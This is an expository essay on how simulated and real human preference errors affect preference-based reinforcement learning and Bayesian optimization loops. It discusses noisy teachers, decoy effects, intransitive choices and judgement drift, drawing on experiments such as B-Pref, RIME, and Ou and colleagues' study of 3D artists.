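Researchers who study real people rarely know the right answer, so many test their learners on simulated people with built-in faults. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a standard set of such tests for preference-based reinforcement learning. A program acting as the teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot, a neural network learns a reward from the answers using the logistic formula, and the robot trains on that reward. Because the teacher answers according to a known reward, researchers can measure how well the robot really does.

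The perfect teacher always prefers the clip with the higher reward. The others each have one departure from this:

- "Mistake" reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- "Stoc" makes logistic errors.
- "Myopic" gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as the last one.
- "Equal" declares a tie when the clips are close.
- "Skip" gives no answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

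Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On a difficult four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the perfect teacher, which had to choose every time. Forcing a teacher to choose may therefore do some harm even when its answer is correct.

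A 10% error rate did surprisingly large damage, given that 1/(1 − 2ε)² is only about 1.6 at that rate. One likely reason is that the errors did not fit the logistic model. When one clip is better by 6λ, that model predicts a wrong answer about once in 400 comparisons, but Mistake gives one every tenth time. Fitting these answers distorts the network's reward. A large network can also memorize individual wrong answers instead of averaging them out. Lee and colleagues tried training the network to treat each answer as only 95% certain, but this barely helped.

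Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, welcomed the B-Pref benchmark but objected that the errors it simulates were based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. Failure on B-Pref can therefore show that an algorithm is fragile, but success is weak evidence that the algorithm will work with human feedback.

Later work tried to filter out the wrong answers. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, relied on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize errors. Their program ignores answers that contradict its current predictions too strongly. If it gave an answer a probability below one in a thousand, it reverses the answer and learns from the reversed version. Cheng and colleagues tested it at several error rates, and at the highest rate they also doubled the number of answers:

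| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (score) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking (score) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

The sample-size formula implies that a learner needs about three times as many answers when the error rate rises from 20% to 30%. Doubling the number of answers recovered a good part of the loss on all three tasks, which roughly fits the formula, although results varied a lot between runs.

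Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no robotics background to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from only 100 answers. If those errors had been uniformly random, 100 answers would have carried about as much information as three perfect ones. The errors were therefore probably concentrated on clips of similar quality, or the students used a reasonable standard that differed from the experts'.

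Where the errors fall can matter as much as how many there are. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with the same share of wrong answers distributed in different ways. On a running task with 30% errors, it scored 473 when the errors were uniform and 182 when they all fell on the pairs that the learner rated closest. With 40% errors, the scores were 309 and 2. RIME detects wrong answers by how strongly they contradict its model's predictions, so it has little basis for detecting errors on pairs that the model rates almost equally.

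This result may be compatible with the idea that errors on close pairs do little harm, though it seems to contradict it. In the logistic model, a person is never wrong more than half the time, whereas this simulated teacher was wrong about every selected pair. The pairs were also close according to the learner's unfinished estimate, and may not have been close in reality.

In another of Li and colleagues' tests, errors on pairs that really look alike did less harm than uniform errors. The teacher for a pole-balancing task was a small vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. It got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly between similar images. The learner still scored −201, where zero would be perfect, compared with −2,237 with uniform errors at the same rate. This advantage is not general, because with larger models, which made fewer mistakes, uniform errors did slightly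 less harm than the models' own. RIME's filter did not reliably help either. Across the different kinds of error, RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of the cases on the running task and in more than half on both walking tasks, even though the other three methods had no filter.

Random errors are less of a problem in very large datasets than when one person answers twenty questions. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between language-model replies. A larger reward model supplied the answers in place of people, and in one condition logistic noise reversed 33.6% of them. The achievable reward still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the fit was slightly looser. Under this law, losing nine tenths of 300,000 comparisons lowers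 the theoretical gain by only about 10%.

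## Choices that break the model: context effects, cycles and absent preferences

Asking more questions averages out random errors, but not errors that the choice model leaves out. Psychologists have studied several of these for decades. A choice between two options can depend on a third. A person can choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. People can also answer without having any preference.

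### A third option that changes the choice

Suppose someone is choosing between two versions of a photograph. Version A is sharper and version B is brighter, and the person picks each half the time. A third version then appears, slightly less sharp and slightly darker than A but still sharper than B. Hardly anyone would pick it, yet it can make people more likely to pick A. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this pattern, the attraction effect, in 1982. Researchers call the third version the decoy, A the target and B the competitor.

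The logistic model cannot produce this effect. Its odds of choosing A rather than B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((f(A) − f(B)) / λ)

whatever else is on the screen. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Switching to the probit model would not help much. Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, describe a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one of the others. Any model with fixed utilities and random errors that do not depend on the other options meets this condition, because a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce could still observe that no data had violated regularity. The 1982 experiment did.

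As a hypothetical example, suppose the decoy moves the choice from 50/50 to 65/35 in A's favor and nobody picks the decoy. With λ = 1, the logistic model gives A a lead of ln(65/35) = 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for this lead runs from about 0.21 to 1.03 after 100 choices and from 0.58 to 0.66 after 10,000. The real lead is zero, so more answers narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The damage depends on how often the decoy appears. If it appears in only half the questions, the fitted lead falls to about 0.30. If B has an equally effective decoy equally often, the two effects cancel.

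### When decoys work

Most early demonstrations of the attraction effect described every option by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability rating of 7.2. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that the effect depended on these numbers. They ran 19 studies with things people could see, taste or recognize, including fruit, drinks, hotel rooms and films, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Decoys lowered the target's share at least as often as they raised it. When a diluted grape drink was added to the options, the share of people choosing the normal grape drink fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

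Frederick and colleagues then offered the same gambles in two formats. When they gave the chance of winning as a number, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28%. When they showed the same chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. They found a similar contrast with a second set of gambles.

Pictures do not always prevent the attraction effect, so a loop that shows photographs can still be affected. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people a photograph of a large and a small bottle of olive oil, both full. Adding a large bottle that was only partly full raised the share choosing the full large one from 42.5% to 69.9%, even though the picture contained no numbers. They argue that the effect depends on whether people perceive an attribute as a magnitude,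 as they do with volume, length or brightness. With attributes such as colour and shape, decoys reduced the target's share. One possible explanation is that someone who sees a white shirt and two blue ones groups the blue shirts together, so the flaws of one count against the other.

The largest recent laboratory test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports the original effect. A journal accepted the study's design before data collection began. The 2,293 participants chose among products such as laptops and paper towels, described in tables or bar graphs. The effect was significant in 23 of 24 display conditions, and people picked the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. It was weaker with bar graphs than with tables, and weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy.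 Bar graphs still show magnitudes, so these results fit Brendl and colleagues' explanation, but they don't show what happens with fruit or hotel rooms.

In shops the effect may be tiny. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated. A wine gained on its rival when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, but preferences shifted by only about 1%. The researchers had to infer what was on the shelves from what other customers bought that day, so many shoppers may never have looked at the decoys.

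The logistic formula can convert these results into the utility that a program would wrongly credit to the target, again with λ = 1:

| Choice | Target's share | Apparent gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles of oil (Brendl and colleagues) | 42.5% to 69.9% | 1.14 |
| Gambles with numbers (Frederick and colleagues) | 14% to 28% | 0.87 |
| Products in tables and graphs (Hasan and colleagues) | 60%, where 50% means no effect | 0.41 |
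| Gambles with wheels (Frederick and colleagues) | 24% to 26% | 0.11 |
| Wine in shops (Devine and colleagues) | up by about 1 point, from near 50% | 0.04 |
| Grape drink (Frederick and colleagues) | 53% to 39% | −0.46 |

The figures for gambles exclude the few people who chose the decoy. No single correction would work for all of these choices, since even the sign of the effect varies.

A meta-analysis of 23 papers, *Where are the context effects?*, found that decoys reliably change the target's share relative to the competitor's but only weakly raise its share of all choices. The evidence against the independence of irrelevant alternatives is therefore stronger than the evidence against regularity. Preference learning is still vulnerable, because a program that records which picture beat which depends on the relative share.

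### Can an optimizer create its own decoys?

The effects of decoys would mostly cancel out if they appeared at random, but an optimizer might place them systematically. Acquisition functions often return to the area around the current favourite, and the comparison-based optimizers that Ou and colleagues used always included the current best option. A close variant of the favourite will sometimes be slightly worse in every respect the person cares about, which makes it a decoy for the favourite. An option from a distant part of the slider range may have no decoy on the screen. The person then chooses the favourite too often, the predicted values around it rise, and the next screen may contain more of its neighbours.

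Hasan and colleagues found that a decoy added 0.41 on average to the favourite's apparent utility. With an effect of that size, a challenger that is really 0.2 better would win only 45% of the time, so the loop would keep the wrong favourite. A challenger that is better by 1 would still win 64% of the time.

Decoys may also cause less trouble in a real loop than this suggests. A loop that shows two pictures at a time has no third option to act as a decoy. In Koyama's grid, most copies have similar neighbours, so the favourite's rivals have decoys too. For changes in colour, a worse copy next to the favourite may even make people less likely to choose it. Near-copies also take clicks from each other, which psychologists call the similarity effect. None of the decoy experiments above involved an optimizer, so it is unclear how large the bias would be in a real loop, or even which option it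 would favour.

A designer could include context in the model. *DeepHalo* (2026) splits an option's utility into an intrinsic part and corrections for the other options present. In the invented example, A and B have the same intrinsic utility, and the decoy adds a correction of 0.62 to A. Distinguishing this correction from a real preference requires choices between A and B both with and without the decoy. With 25 pictures, there are 600 such corrections even if each depends on only one other picture. Twenty answers cannot determine 600 numbers, so the designer would have to assume that similar pictures have similar effects.

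### Preferences that run in a circle

The attraction effect requires a third option, but choices can also contradict a utility function when people see only two options at a time. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tested whether people can reliably violate transitivity, using five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble offered a slightly higher chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, up to e, which offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A disc showed the chance of winning without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

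Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences in probability and choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. The difference in probability between a and e would be too large to ignore, so they would choose e. Their choices would form a cycle, with a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session. The eight who showed signs of this pattern came back for five weekly sessions and judged every pair 20 times. Six made majority choices that violated transitivity, and for five the violation was statistically significant. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. In interviews, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. Tversky had selected people likely to show the pattern, so the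 experiment does not measure how common it is, and he did not intend it to.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if their preferences are transitive on every occasion. They describe an academic who meets a student at the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C), whichever is nearest to where she taught that day. By distance, her order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

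Such changes can only explain cycles up to a certain strength. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so for any mixture of rankings, the shares of the time that each choice is made add up to at most 2. The academic's shares add up to exactly 2. A person who makes each choice in the cycle 70% of the time has a total of 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

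Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies with this kind of test and concluded that violations were no more frequent than chance would produce. For example, the student with the 85% figures chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a total of 2.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 2. With only 20 answers per pair, the standard error of this total is about 0.17, so chance could easily account for the excess.

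Other researchers have found cycles that are harder to explain away. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three prizes with equal probability:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

If all three are drawn independently, A pays more than B five times out of nine, and the same odds hold for B over C and C over A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern for lotteries of this type, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences with random variation.

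Cycles therefore seem to be real but uncommon among options not designed to produce them. An optimizer could still create the conditions for a cycle by accident. If each round makes the photograph a little darker and its colours a little nicer, the person may ignore the change in brightness every time. After ten rounds, the picture may be so dark that they would prefer the original. The program would detect this only if it showed the original again.

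### What a fitted utility makes of a cycle

Suppose a person compares each pair of three options 100 times and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each. Each option wins 70 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other, for a total of 100. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model must match these totals. Equal utilities do so, because they predict 50 wins against each rival, so the model gives all three options the same utility. This implies that the person is indifferent, although they have a clear majority choice for every pair.

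No amount of data corrects this. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no utility fits the data, Bradley-Terry training targets the utilities whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

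This weighting is a problem for a loop because the acquisition function chooses the pairs. If the program asks the person to compare A with B eight times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted utility of A is 0.34 above C and 0.68 above B. If it asks about B and C eight times as often, B has the highest fitted utility. The person's answer probabilities are the same in both cases, so the change in winner comes from the program's choice of questions.

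Perfect transitivity would not guarantee a good fit either. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the logistic formula requires them to pick A over C 84% of the time. If they pick A over C only 70% of the time, their choices don't fit the model, but they still rank A above B and B above C. The fitted gaps will be somewhat wrong, but the program will still find the right favourite.

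The dispute over Tversky's students also affects what a designer should do about a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model would represent the academic with three classrooms as indifferent, but each day she has a best meeting place, which a program could find by asking where she is teaching. If the cycle is real, there may be no best option to find. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes an approach by Munos and colleagues that treats the problem as a game between two players. For a symmetric cycle, the solution is to choose each option a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors, which does not help much if someone only wants to post one photograph.

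Comparisons of two options may not reveal what kind of variation is present. Suppose half of a group ranks three pictures A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would in a second group where all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first group likes B best, while a third of the second group does. Asking people to rank all three pictures would show the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a more general result by Qin and colleagues, who showed that when people differ, rankings of at least three options are necessary to identify the underlying preferences.

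### Answers without a preference

Tversky's students had to choose, even if they saw no difference that mattered. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this format hides both indifference and the lack of any preference. Forced answers can be random, but some come from a rule for breaking ties, such as "take the larger prize" or "click the left picture". If a program always puts the current favourite on the left, the second rule systematically biases the answers towards it.

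Indifference and the lack of a preference can be hard to tell apart, but a small improvement to one option affects them differently. If someone is indifferent between two photographs, slightly improving one should settle the choice. If they do not know how to weigh a lovely sky in one against natural skin tones in the other, a slightly better sky may leave them as unsure as before. Equal utilities can represent indifference, but no utilities can represent the second case, because the improved photograph would need a higher utility than the original, yet neither utility could be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other photograph.

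If people can decline to choose, the program needs a way to handle those answers. Ou and colleagues discarded them, partly because they thought that replacing them with random choices might harm the search. But discarding ties can make a nearly indifferent person seem to have a fairly strong preference. Suppose a person says "equal" 80% of the time, picks A 15% of the time and picks B 5% of the time. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining answers, and the logistic model gives it a lead of 1.10. If the person had broken the ties by flipping a coin, A would have won 55% of all answers and had a lead of only 0.20.

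Mikkola and colleagues suggest accepting "I don't know" as an answer and designing an acquisition function that avoids areas where the feedback is inconsistent, but they leave the design to future research. Avoiding such areas could also mean missing the best option, which may lie in one of them.

People may also form a preference while answering. Starting around 1970, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, so the method of asking affects the answer. A program that collects both choices and ratings could therefore get two different rankings from the same person, even if the person made no mistakes.

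Constructed preferences can also look consistent. In experiments that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students first considered an arbitrary number, which then affected how much they would pay for ordinary products. But their prices for different products still made sense relative to each other. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness".

Someone using the photo system might settle on warm colours in the same way, because the first grid happened to contain an attractive warm picture. Every later answer could be transitive and repeatable, and the loop would converge quickly, but that consistency would not show that the preference existed before the session. This may not matter for a purely personal choice if the person would have been equally happy with a cool picture. It matters more for a task like summarizing a text, where the first examples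 could lead someone to settle on a style that leaves out important facts.

### When the error model itself is wrong

Constructed preferences and decoys leave the designer with the same difficulty, because the answers fit several combinations of goals and biases. The 65/35 split could come from a person who prefers A and ignores the decoy, or equally from one who likes A and B the same but is swayed towards A by the decoy. Asking again without the decoy would show whether it changes the choice. If it does, the designer still can't tell which choice reflects what the person wants without assuming that people choose better when there is no decoy.

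Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. In an extreme example, reversing the signs of both f and λ in the logistic formula leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same clicks could therefore come from someone who usually picks what they like or from someone who wants the opposite and usually fails to pick it. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, since some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one.

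Preference learning can still work despite this, because common sense rules out the idea that users systematically pick the pictures they hate. More plausible alternatives, such as a decoy effect of unknown size, are harder to rule out this way.

A slightly wrong model of how a person behaves can also lead to a very wrong estimate of their utility. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that an adversary could construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

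On the logistic curve, a small error in a probability near 100% can greatly change the lead. A 99.9% chance of choosing A corresponds to a lead of 6.9, and a 99% chance to a lead of 4.6, so occasional slips of the finger that the model leaves out can remove a third of the apparent lead. Near 50%, the same change in probability moves the lead by less than 0.04. An error in a very large lead often does no harm if the program only has to find the favourite. It does more harm if the program has to weigh that lead against other gains and losses, as a robot does when it trains on a learned reward.

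Biases can even help a program infer what people want, if it models the biases correctly. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various systematic biases. Treating these people as merely noisy led to much worse inferences than using the right model of their bias. With the right model, some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones did.

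A decoy could help show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose a person who makes no random errors picks B over A, but switches to A when A's decoy appears. If the decoy adds a known 0.62 to A's value, the program can infer that B's real lead is between 0 and 0.62. A perfectly rational person would pick B both times, which would reveal nothing about the size of the lead. However, the decoy's effect is hard to know. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the corresponding figure ranged from 0.18 to 0.85 depending on the display.

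In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady conclude from such problems that researchers need better models of how people give feedback. The Boltzmann distribution extends the logistic choice rule to many options. They want models to be personal, because a novice and an expert can judge different things, and contextual, because a doctor assessing medical advice may be more careful than someone talking to a phone. They also want models to be dynamic, because people learn and get tired during the interaction.

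Their paper is a position statement without experiments, and they concede that realistic models will probably make learning harder. When they wrote it, attempts to learn people's biases from data had produced mixed results. In a loop with twenty answers per person, there is hardly enough data to estimate both that person's taste and their biases, so most assumptions about biases have to come from studies of other people. The decoy experiments suggest that the results of such studies may not carry over from one display to another.

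## Judgements that shift during a session

Drift occurs when the standard or goal by which a person judges changes while the loop is running. Constructed preferences, by contrast, can settle early and then stay fixed. A person who drifts may mean both the old answer and the new one, in which case neither is a mistake. *The Human in the Infinite Loop* gives the most detailed account of a loop that may have been affected by drift, based on three months in which Ou and colleagues followed two professional 3D artists.

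### A loop that rarely ended well

A 3D model is usually a mesh of polygons. A mesh with fewer polygons is easier to render, but removing too many spoils its shape. The artists' company worked with models of up to several million polygons, and simplifying them by hand usually took days or weeks.

Ou and colleagues built a program that simplifies a model by removing polygons, and nine parameters control how it does this. In each round, the program showed an artist four simplified versions of a model. The artist rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 to skip a version with faulty geometry. The program turned these ratings into comparisons and used preferential Bayesian optimization to compute the next four versions. The rounds continued until the artist was satisfied or reset the process.

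The two artists produced 549 sequences of ratings. Of these, 415 ended in the first round, before the program had used any answers. The other 134 lasted 4.1 rounds on average and 23 at most, and only 16 of them (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory result.

That figure is hard to interpret because an artist could stop after one round either when a version was good enough or when none was worth pursuing. The tool's overall success rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 415 short sequences ended well, to 79%, if all of them did. The artists may also have continued mainly with the models that were hardest to simplify.

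In a follow-up lab study, 20 people simplified five easier models, including a teapot and a cow. Only four had more than a year of industry experience. Each person worked on every model twice, once with the polygon edges visible and once without, and had to stop at the eleventh round. Of the 200 sequences, 97 (48.5%) ended satisfactorily.

If the program was learning what people wanted, their ratings should have tended to rise. Seventy-nine lab sequences had the four rounds that the trend test required. Ou and colleagues set aside 36 as stationary, meaning that the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. The mean rating rose significantly in only four of the other 43. The program's estimate of the best degree of simplification rose in three sequences and fell in six.

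### Two identical heads

Afterwards, the researchers went through some of the contradictory ratings with the artists. One artist had rated four versions of a head 5, 3, 4 and 1 in the same round, although the last two were identical. No utility based on the visible result can fit these ratings, because it would have to rank the version rated 3 both below and above the same head. If the two identical heads came from different parameter settings, the program would also have learned a strong preference between settings that made no visible difference.

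The artist said his ratings depended heavily on what he had seen before, and that he tended to call one model terrible in every round. This habit gives one version a low rating each time, even if all four are equally good. He also said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores "because I had decided on a different objective". For example, he might decide to keep more visual quality and accept less simplification.

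Other contradictions probably did not come from drift. The second artist gave all four versions of a wheel a 5 because he had looked only at the front, though one had faulty geometry at the back. He also rated one cylinder lower than an almost identical one with more polygons, which he said handled the difficult inner edges better. Ou and colleagues count this as a mental shortcut, but it may have been a professional judgement that they did not share.

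### How the program's output could shift the judgements

Ou and colleagues explain the inconsistencies with several ideas from psychology, including anchoring, the influence of earlier information on later judgements. They use the term broadly, for any effect of earlier versions on a rating. In the classic experiments, people's estimates move towards the anchor, but a good earlier version could equally make the next one look worse by contrast.

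Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. An artist who has found a fairly good version may treat it as something already owned, and reject unfamiliar versions that are worse in some respect. After several good versions, the artist may also hardly notice further improvements but still mark down flaws. Finally, the artist may change the goal.

The program's behaviour could strengthen these effects. Acquisition functions have to try uncertain settings, so worse versions often follow a good one. One artist was frustrated to see more flawed results after a partially good one. If he then stopped comparing bad versions closely, the program would learn less from his answers and might produce another bad round.

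A stricter standard and a new goal would do different kinds of damage. If an artist becomes stricter and takes one star off every version, the order of the versions stays the same, so the learner is not misled. But the artist may never be satisfied, because the standard for stopping rises along with the results. In the thesis, Ou discusses the study as a problem of when a loop ends. A new goal, by contrast, changes the order of the versions, so the old answers steer the search in the wrong direction.

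### People or optimizer?

The case of the identical heads is the strongest evidence that human judgement was unreliable, because no optimizer could have caused it. But the researchers chose their examples from the contradictory ratings, so the examples don't show how common such ratings were. Neither study tested whether inconsistent ratings caused the failures, and Ou and colleagues say they examined only correlations.

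The researchers fitted the psychological explanations to the data afterwards, and these are rather flexible. The paper uses the wheel to illustrate mental shortcuts, loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, but the artist said he had not noticed the flaw.

Ou and colleagues argue that the failures probably began with human error, because the program started every sequence from the same prior. However, an unsuitable prior or a poor search rule could make a program that always starts the same way fail in most sequences, even if the person never made a mistake.

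A baseline could have separated these possibilities, but the studies didn't compare the program with random versions or an automatic method. Even with error-free simulated users, Koyama's optimizer took more than four rounds to do significantly better than random grids on a ten-parameter problem. The artists' program had nine parameters, and their longer sequences lasted about four rounds on average. The two systems differ in many ways, but even perfect answers might not have helped much in so few rounds.

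The limit of eleven rounds probably cut off some lab sequences that would have succeeded with more rounds, but it cannot explain all the failures. There were 103 unsuccessful sequences and only 79 sequences with four or more rounds, so at least 24 of the failures ended within three rounds, either because people gave up or for some other reason.

The lack of rising ratings is also weak evidence. With four rounds, a test that looks for trends in both directions cannot reach the usual 5% level, however good the loop is, because four different values in random order rise every time or fall every time in 2 cases out of 24, or about 8%. Most of the 79 sequences were longer, but even if the mean rating rose by one star over eleven rounds, with a typical random scatter of 0.6 stars, a standard test would detect the rise only about a third of the time.

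Ratings can also stay flat while the results improve, if people become stricter at the same pace. Even if their standards stayed the same, the mean of the four ratings would understate progress, because the program deliberately includes versions whose quality is uncertain. In a later experiment by Ou with texts and photographs, however, ratings did rise.

In these studies, the loop often failed and its users sometimes contradicted themselves, but the failures could have come from the users, the optimizer or both. Running the same program with simulated users, first perfectly consistent and then with controlled errors, would help identify the source. Ou and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for future work.

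### Stricter standards and new goals elsewhere

There is much better evidence that standards can change while preferences between options stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed language models. Voters can pick the better reply, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The analysis covered only models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024.

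"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The researchers tracked individual voters by network address and found that they became harsher too. But among votes for one of the two replies, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes. Harder questions could have produced some of the increase in "both are bad" votes, although controlling for the type and difficulty of the questions barely changed it.

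These changes took months, while a session with an optimizer may last minutes. Chen and colleagues also looked for a faster effect and found that seeing stronger models in one vote did not make people harsher in the next. This is weak evidence against the idea that one good version immediately makes the next look worse. However, Arena voters can ask a new question each time, whereas an artist keeps seeing the same head and can compare it more directly with earlier versions.

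Goals can change as well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that grading the output of language models changed people's criteria, which it calls "criteria drift". Two participants had required every entity in a reply to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the replies varied, they wanted to require this only of most entities. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people really change their criteria or merely respond to the particular outputs in front of them.

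This difference matters for an optimizer. If an artist learns from the first rounds that a certain saving in polygons always ruins the shape, the new goal is better informed and the later answers deserve more weight. If the new goal merely reflects four odd examples, the later answers may be no better than the earlier ones, even though the ratings could be the same as in the first case.

### Why drift looks like noise

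Even detecting a shift in judgement is difficult. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas on two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared both times, which the researchers were not told in advance. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real change.

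Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of about 4.4 points could count as a real change of opinion with 95% confidence. This threshold comes from the typical error of a single rating, which was 1.585 points:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4

The factor √2 accounts for the error in both ratings. A real drop in a researcher's opinion from 8 to 5 would stay below the threshold.

Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned a program to the first ratings and used it to select new AI-generated ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier AI-generated ones, but the gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. They conclude that the improvement was temporary because human standards had drifted. That seems too strong, because the corrected difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which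 is compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss. Subtracting the change in a single noisy rating also adds noise.

Comparisons have the same problem. If someone sees the same two pictures five times and picks a, a, a, b, b, a stable preference with a few slips can still be more likely than a change of mind. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the person would change their mind once, equally likely in either direction and between any two consecutive answers. Bayes' rule raises that chance to 36% if the error rate is 0.2, and to 19% if it is 0.3.

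A real loop has even less evidence, because it rarely repeats a question five times. It has to compare answers about different options, using an uncertain model of the person's taste. A change of goal can also raise the program's estimate of the error rate, so that it gives less weight to the new answers, which are the most useful ones.

### Saved results and repeated questions

Ou and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none of them. The simplest is a timeline of saved results that the user can return to and compare with new versions. This should reduce the fear of losing a good result, and a direct comparison depends less on memory. The program could also highlight what has changed between rounds, which might have helped with the faulty wheel. Another option is to show whether the program is exploring or refining.

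Another suggestion is to show earlier results again and check whether the person still judges them the same way. Ou and colleagues point out that this takes extra rounds and that the check itself assumes stable preferences. Comparing quick repeats with later ones would partly solve the second problem, since slips lower agreement in both cases but drift lowers it mainly after a delay. But if agreement fell from 80% for quick repeats to 65% for later ones, a study would need about 135 repeats of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is possible across many users but not in one session.

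With enough data, fixed reference items can be used to correct for a shared change in standards. For each of 18 models on Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. An optimizer could keep one old version on the screen for the same purpose. This would help if the artist had become stricter, but if the artist's goal had changed, the old version might have become better or worse relative to the others.

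### Giving old answers less weight

When goals change, the program can discount old answers. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) uses a version of Bayesian optimization for functions that change over time, with a sliding window that keeps only recent data. A gentler method gives each answer less weight as it ages.

Suppose each answer counts 80% as much as the one after it. In the earlier example of a person who picked a ten times and then b ten times, this raises the probability that b is better from 50% to 98%.

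Discounting older answers limits how much evidence the program can accumulate. At this rate, even a very long series of answers holds only about as much information as nine equally weighted ones. If the person never changes their mind but has an error rate of 0.3, the program identifies the better picture about 90% of the time, however many questions it asks. At an error rate of 0.4, it does so about 73% of the time. Slower discounting would reduce these errors, but the program would take longer to detect a new goal.

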